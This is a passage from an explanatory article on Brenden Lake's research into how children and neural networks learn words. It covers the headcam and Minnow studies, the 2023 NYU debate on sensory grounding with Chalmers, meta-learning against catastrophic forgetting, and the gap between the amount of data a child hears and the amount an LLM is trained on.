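In the control, shown in the second row, the utterances no longer matched what the child was seeing. The network then learned almost nothing about words, so its success with the original data came from the pairing of utterances with what the child saw.

The first column understates CLIP's advantage from training on 400 million images rather than one child's video, because the frames are often cluttered, with several nameable things in view, which makes them hard for CLIP too. On clean photographs the child-trained network was far behind, scoring above 50% for only 16 of the 64 kinds of object. It could apply some of the words it had learned to new pictures, but not many, and not well. It mistakenly associated "hand" with sand because people mostly said "hand" while the child was playing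 with sand.

The follow-up addresses two concerns about the original result. The original test frames came from the same videos as the training data, but a network trained only on other videos of the same child still scored 57.1%. That child's videos might also have been unusually easy to learn from, so Vong and Lake used automatic transcription to train networks on videos of all three children in the collection, over 500 hours in total. On a new test with 41 categories, the best networks scored 51%, 49% and 43% on videos of the child they had learned from. The 43% was for a child whose parents often talked about things that were not in view. Networks trained on the other two children did worse on the white-background photographs, at 30% and 28%.

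More data helped only a little. Accuracy was 56.9% with automatic transcripts of the original videos and 63.2% with all of that child's videos, about 3.5 times as much data as in the original study.

The network still lacks much of a child's experience. It learns from still frames, which makes verbs hard to learn, and from transcripts, so it never has to find words in a stream of sound. It goes through the same recordings many times, and it can't reach for a ball or ask for one. It has no goals and no idea of what the speaker intends. It benefits indirectly from the child's actions, because the child chose where to look. Vong and colleagues claim that simple association can get word learning started, but they say their results don't rule out a role for more sophisticated abilities, especially later in childhood.

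Lake drew a broader lesson, telling Scientific American that "today's models don't need as much input as they're getting" to make meaningful generalizations. The study gives some support for this in linking common nouns to pictures. But the network can't hold a conversation or write a program, so the study doesn't show how little text an LLM would need to learn to do either.

### Practice at learning words from text

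Lake and Baroni had suggested that a language model could alternate between ordinary next-word prediction and practice with new words. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, which Lake co-authored, using a method called Minnow. Minnow takes five sentences that contain the same word, such as "ski", and replaces the word with a placeholder. The model reads "Susie learned to [blank] last winter" and further examples, and has to predict each next sentence, including the placeholder. It then moves on to another word. The placeholder is always the same, so the model can infer its meaning only from the surrounding sentences.

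Wang and colleagues trained small models from scratch in this way, mixing in ordinary text. One set of models learned from speech addressed to children, and another from a broader collection that also included children's books and Wikipedia articles. The collections contained 5.8 million and 7.8 million words or other text units, about as many as a child hears in a year. In the test, a model saw four sentences for each of four unfamiliar words and had to decide which word belonged in a new sentence.

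| Model | Speech to children | Broader collection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small model trained with Minnow | 72% | 77% |
| Llama-3 8B, an LLM from Meta | 71% | 78% |
| Llama-3 8B after Minnow training | 79% | 87% |

Random guessing would score 25% on the test. The small models matched an LLM trained on vastly more text, though only on this one skill. A model can sometimes answer correctly by matching sentences by topic, without learning much about the word. Llama was also at a slight disadvantage because it saw a made-up word like "dax" in place of the blank, which may have misled it.

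A stricter test removed the topic clue. The model saw one example of each of two new words, such as a noun and a verb, and had to choose which one fit an unrelated sentence. Llama scored 64% and the Minnow-trained version 83%, compared with 50% for guessing. The trained version could also write reasonable definitions. From one sentence about a disappointing antique watch, it defined "swiz" as "a thing that is not genuine or authentic", which is close to the actual meaning, a deception or trick.

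Wang and colleagues adjusted only Llama's vectors for two special symbols, the placeholder and the mark between sentences, and left all its other weights unchanged. This suggests that Llama already had much of the ability and that the training mainly taught it when to apply it. Some of the test words and sentences may also have been in Llama's original training data. The small models don't have this problem because Wang and colleagues kept the test words out of their training.

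These models learn one new word at a time, from text alone, and from the pooled speech of many families. Wang and colleagues say a more realistic version would connect words to what they refer to and use the experience of a single child, as the headcam study did.

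## Lake's arguments about meaning, training and scale

The small networks in Lake's experiments learned to combine words or to connect them with pictures. People who know a word can do both, and much more. In *Word Meaning in Minds and Machines*, Lake and Gregory Murphy, a New York University psychologist who studies concepts, asked what a system would need in order to know words as fully as people do. The paper appeared online in 2021 and in a volume of *Psychological Review* in 2023, and its experiments use models older than ChatGPT.

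### What knowing a word involves

Lake and Murphy start from a common view in psychology that a word points to a concept, which is part of what a person knows about the world. Suppose Marjorie tells Todd she can't come to a reception "because of Fred", and explains that Fred is her dog. Todd understands because he knows that someone has to feed a dog and let it out, though Marjorie mentioned neither. His concept of a dog also lets him recognize one when he sees it, so it connects the word to actual dogs.

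On this view, a theory of word meaning has to explain at least five abilities, all of which people can use during one family dinner.

| What people do with words | At the dinner table |
| --- | --- |
| Describe what they perceive | Saying "That knife is dirty" |
| Choose words to suit a goal | Wanting a particular kind of knife and asking for it |
| Act on a request | Fetching a clean knife and not a spoon |
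| Combine concepts | Understanding that a "butter knife" is a short, blunt knife for butter |
| Change their beliefs | Learning that forks go on the left |

Lake and Murphy allow that a model without cameras or hands could still be a theory of human word meaning, provided its representations would support these abilities if cameras and hands were added. They don't tell engineers to change course, because a translation system can be very useful without understanding words as people do.

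### Where text patterns fell short

A model trained on text represents each word as a vector, which it learns from the words that appear nearby. Lake and Murphy found that this captures similarity fairly well. A method from the 1990s put "barked", "wagging" and "leash" close to "dog", though these words are associated with dogs rather than similar in meaning. A newer method put "puppy", "canine" and "cat" close to it instead. But knowing what a word resembles is not enough to use it. The vector for "knife" may be related to those for "blade" and "sharp", yet the model has learned those words, too, only from other words.

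To test how models combine concepts, Lake and Murphy used phrases from a study that Murphy published in 1988. People consider losing money more typical of empty stores than of stores or of empty things, because they know that stores need customers to make money. Lake and Murphy compared the probability that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, gave to "lose money" after "Empty stores" and after four alternatives, such as "Regular stores" and "Empty things". GPT-2 matched people's judgments on 7 of 15 phrases, while random choice would match about 3. It rated new saws as more likely to be rusty than ancient ones.

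In the test of beliefs, models had to say which of four groups (birds, fish, insects or mammals) each of 31 animals belongs to. BERT, a Google model trained to fill in missing words, was right 77% of the time when the sentence began "Squirrels are" and 55% when it began "A squirrel is". The two wordings produced different answers for about half of the animals. For example, BERT classed "whales" as mammals but "a whale" as a fish. GPT-2 did better but still gave conflicting answers for about a third of the animals. It is hard to credit a model with a belief about whales if its answer changes between the singular and the plural.

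These failures have not lasted. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) write that today's LLMs are no longer extremely sensitive to wording, so Lake himself no longer relies on part of the 2021 evidence. The argument about goals depends less on GPT-2. Lake and Murphy pointed out that people look for words to express something they want to say, whereas a language model learns to produce whatever words are likely to come next. Developers have since trained LLMs to follow instructions, which makes the contrast less stark. Lake and Murphy's tests can't settle whether that training gives a model anything like a wish to communicate.

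### The debate over grounding

On March 24, 2023, shortly after the release of GPT-4, New York University held a public debate titled *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?* The announcement from the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness lists Lake on the "yes" side with the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning. The philosopher David Chalmers, the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick and the psychologist Gary Lupyan argued for "no". Lake gave a qualified yes to the debate's question and a strong yes to the narrower question of whether models need grounding to understand words as people do.

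Chalmers had given his reply in a lecture that January. In the published version, *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (Chalmers, 2024), he includes Lake and Murphy among the critics he answers. He reconstructs their shared argument as two premises, that language models have no senses and that genuine thought requires senses. If both are true, language models do not genuinely think. He mainly attacks the second premise.

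Chalmers starts with a thought experiment by the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who imagined a man created in mid-air, unable to see anything or feel his own limbs. Avicenna held that this man would still be sure of his own existence. Chalmers goes further and imagines a being that has never had any senses. It might begin with arithmetic, judge that one plus one is two and eventually prove that there are infinitely many primes. This seems conceivable, and Chalmers argues that what seems conceivable is possible unless someone can show a hidden obstacle. One proposed obstacle is that all concepts consist partly of sensory experience. He finds that plausible for "red" but not for "two". Even if it were true of every human concept, that wouldn't show it was true of other kinds of mind.

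Chalmers accepts that such a being would miss a lot. It could not fully grasp redness or pain, or know how to ride a bicycle. But language would give it more to think about. If it reads that Obama was president and comes from Hawaii, it can think about Obama, because the name reached it through a chain of speakers that leads back to him. Chalmers (2023) therefore concludes in his debate slides, *do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, that some sorts of thinking require sensory grounding but thinking in general does not. He answers the question of whether current LLMs understand with "mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question.

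The two sides disagree less than the debate format suggests. Chalmers asks which minds are possible, while Lake and Murphy ask how word meaning works in people. A mind without senses could understand prime numbers perfectly and still not know what a knife is in the way a cook does. Chalmers also says he has not shown that LLMs think. His argument is a good answer to the claim that a system without senses can't mean anything at all, but it does not refute Lake's strong yes.

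They differ more on how much the lack of senses matters in practice. Chalmers notes that the versions of GPT-4 with and without image training had very similar scores on standardized tests, including law school exams. Such exams consist mostly of text, so they barely test what a model knows about knives. More relevant studies by Pavlick and others suggest that a model trained only on text arranges colors and spatial directions in nearly the same pattern as a model that also learns from images. If so, people's writing contains a lot of what they learn by looking. Chalmers accepts that this is still an indirect kind of sensory grounding, since people with senses wrote the text.

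### What images add

Models that take in images challenge the other premise, that language models have no senses. Chalmers leaves open whether an image file counts as sensory input in the relevant sense. A computer turns both pictures and text into binary numbers, and he finds it puzzling that such a small difference should determine whether a model has sensory concepts.

Lake and Murphy welcomed training on images but did not think it would be enough. They tested a captioning system trained on about 1,600 scenes with suitcases and 2,750 with umbrellas. It did well on similar scenes, including one with cats in a suitcase, but it captioned a picture of a car with its hood open "a blue car with a suitcase on top of it". They also tested a network that had recognized ordinary umbrellas perfectly, using photographs of animals sheltering under leaves or flowers. Out of 1,000 possible labels, "umbrella"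 had a median rank of 181, and for some of the pictures it ranked below labels such as "volcano" and "rotisserie". A person may not spontaneously call a leaf an umbrella, but anyone can see why the word fits. An umbrella's function is to keep off rain, which a picture doesn't show directly.

This evidence came from a handful of pictures and a system that is now very old. Griffiths and colleagues describe newer models that can draw a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square. People and models are about equally good at checking whether a generated image matches its description. The models still have trouble with rare combinations and with keeping track of which property belongs to which object. So the gap in perception has narrowed since 2021, which weakens the part of Lake and Murphy's case that rested on caption errors.

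In December 2025, Lake told Spike that some of the risks of chatbots come from systems "not really understanding how to help somebody, or what somebody is looking for". This is close to the 2021 complaint about goals, but it concerns the user's goals.

### The problem of incentive and practice

Lake's argument about training begins with a different failure, catastrophic forgetting, to which neural networks are prone. A network that learns to classify animals and then learns to classify written characters may lose the first skill almost completely. Irie and Lake point out that ordinary training does nothing to discourage this. While the network learns the characters, it is scored only on characters, so forgetting the animals does not lower its score. They call this the problem of incentive and practice, because training neither rewards the skill researchers want nor gives the network a chance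 to practice it.

The usual remedy is to build in a safeguard by hand, such as a penalty for changing weights that mattered for the earlier task. That protects the weights, which is only indirectly related to remembering the animals, and in practice it works imperfectly. Irie and Lake prefer to make the wanted skill itself the thing that training scores. Each practice episode then has three parts:

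1. The demonstrations are what the network gets to learn from. Here they are labeled animals followed by labeled characters.
2. The query is a set of new pictures of both kinds.
3. The target is the set of correct labels.

Training adjusts the network's weights, written θ, to make this probability as large as possible across many episodes:

p_θ(target | demonstrations, query)

Suppose the query has one character and one animal, and the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 for the character but only 0.2 for the animal. Training on characters alone would count just the 0.9, which leaves little to improve. The episode's score is the product of both, 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the network can raise it most by remembering more about the animals.

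Irie and other colleagues had used this method on a standard test in which a network learns handwritten digits in stages. The method succeeded where hand-designed learning methods had failed. Their network's memory had a fixed size, so it could not keep every example and had to learn which information to store.

Irie and Lake apply the same scheme to four classic weaknesses of neural networks and argue that ordinary text already gives LLMs some of the practice they need.

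| Weakness | What the network practices | Similar practice in ordinary text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Systematic generalization | Learning new words, then understanding them in new combinations | A text introduces a term and reuses it in a new phrase |
| Catastrophic forgetting | Learning two tasks in turn, then answering questions about both | A topic comes back later in the same passage |
| Learning from few examples | Seeing a few labeled pictures, then labeling new ones | Each next word shows at once whether the model has caught on |
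| Reasoning in several steps | Producing the steps of a solution as well as the answer | Textbooks and lessons work through problems step by step |

The last row fits the scheme loosely, as Irie and Lake acknowledge. It usually involves a problem and a worked solution, without demonstrations, so it is more a case of well-chosen training data than of meta-learning.

This account explains why LLMs can do things nobody designed them to do, without treating those abilities as a mysterious effect of size. But it can be made to fit any result afterward, by assuming that the training data contained the right practice if a model succeeds and lacked it if the model fails. It yields a prediction only when someone measures or controls the practice beforehand, as in Lake's experiments with small networks and the word-learning study with Minnow. For commercial LLMs, the explanation remains plausible but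 largely untested.

Irie and Lake describe several limits of their approach. A researcher has to state the problem as demonstrations, query and target, and they aren't sure that every human ability fits that form. Someone usually has to invent the episodes. As with MLC, practice at one sort of problem will probably not carry over to very different ones. The scheme also leaves out an advantage that people have. They study differently if a teacher warns them that the old material will be on the final exam, whereas a network in ordinary training gets no information about the coming test.

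### What scale has achieved

If practice is what matters, more text should help because it contains more practice. Lake has given this more weight over time. In 2021, Lake and Murphy treated GPT-3 as a convenient test of scale, because it had much the same design as GPT-2 but over 100 times as many parameters and 25 times as much data. They were impressed by its in-context learning, which they compared to the flexibility of human word knowledge, but they considered GPT-3 no closer to people than GPT-2 in perception, goals and beliefs. In one sample news article, GPT-3 described a church's split as the second in its history and three sentences later mentioned another split. It scored 47% and 58% on the two versions of an English reading test for Chinese students, compared with about 90% and 93% for the best model.

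Some readers objected that GPT-3 was so good that its abilities must be "real" in some way. Lake and Murphy replied that a model can continue a story well without understanding its beginning, and that people, too, can talk for some time about a subject they barely understand. The reply was reasonable for a model that did poorly on reading tests, but it is harder to defend for models that do well on them.

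By 2023, Lake and Baroni conceded that scale might come to emulate the kind of training that MLC provides. Griffiths and colleagues go further in a paper with five equal authors, including Lake and Pavlick, who had been on opposite sides of the debate two years earlier. They call scale "certainly a factor" in the ability of LLMs to combine ideas, alongside the right incentives and practice. Even for GPT-2, most of the sentences it wrote had a grammatical structure that matched no sentence in its training data. Newer models can write a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes, a combination unlikely to appear in their training data.

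Fodor and Pylyshyn inferred from people's systematic behavior that the human mind works with symbols. Neural networks now behave in similar ways without built-in symbols, so Griffiths and colleagues argue that the behavior alone no longer supports the inference. They distinguish the problem a mind has to solve from how it solves it, using bird flight as an analogy. Aerodynamics explains why wings produce lift, while feathers and muscles explain how a bird produces it. Similarly, logic or grammar may describe the mind's problem, while something more like a neural network solves it.

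They don't say that LLMs match people in coherence or truthfulness, and they note that a misspelling or a change of tone can still lead a model to give an unsafe answer. The successful networks learned from language, computer code and mathematics, which are all symbolic systems, so nobody knows yet whether a network could develop the same abilities without so much exposure to symbols.

### The data gap

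Scale has done much less to close the gap in data. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that a person experiences roughly 10 million to 100 million words of language, while an LLM is trained on trillions. Even one trillion is 10,000 to 100,000 times the human amount. Language models trained on a human-sized amount of text produce less impressive results.

Griffiths and colleagues attribute the difference to inductive biases, the tendencies that lead a learner to prefer one conclusion over another when the evidence fits both. Told that "1,2 → 3" is valid, one learner may guess that "3,4 → 5" is also valid because it continues along the number line, while another may guess "3,4 → 3" because it shares more characters with the example. People seem to start life with useful biases, such as a tendency to follow objects and look for causes, whereas an LLM has to acquire such biases from its training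 text.

Comparing children and LLMs by word count is not perfectly fair. A child starts with what evolution has provided, while an LLM's training arguably has to make up for the lack of both evolution and childhood. But a child also gets years of sights, sounds and actions that word counts leave out, and may need fewer words partly because they are grounded in that experience. Lake's headcam study was a first attempt to test this, though networks trained on such video do not yet have strong symbolic abilities.

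The data gap is a serious objection to LLMs as models of how children learn, but a much weaker objection to their usefulness. A company that wants a capable model can use the text that already exists, and larger models trained on more text have repeatedly gained abilities that critics thought would require a new design. Lake and Murphy accepted that the engineering approach would be sufficient for many uses.

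Griffiths and colleagues attribute recent progress to the transformer design and new training methods as well as to size. In a transformer, information at one point in a text can direct attention to another point, which helps the model recombine what it has learned. Developers have also trained models to reason through problems in explicit steps. These changes fit Lake's general view that how a model learns matters as well as how big it is. They are only weak evidence for his particular method, because most of them have little to do with practising new combinations of words. Models also still need trillions of words of training text.

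Better performance does not necessarily make a model more like a person. Tal Linzen, a linguist at New York University and Google, discussed an example in *Language, Cognition, and the Limits of LLMs*, a May 2026 episode of the podcast The Information Bottleneck. His lab compares language models with records of people's eye movements and reading times. As models get better at predicting the next word, they become worse at modeling how people process language.

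Lake's recent work is often about predicting what people do. IVADO's *LLMs, Cognitive Science, Linguistics, and Neuroscience* lists his talk for a February 2025 workshop in Berkeley as "More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-Transformer models". Such models combine the probabilistic and neural-network traditions he trained in. He told Spike that there is a "huge push" to make AI systems do mathematics more accurately. He would also like a model that struggles with algebra the way a middle school student does, so that researchers could try out new ways of teaching on it.
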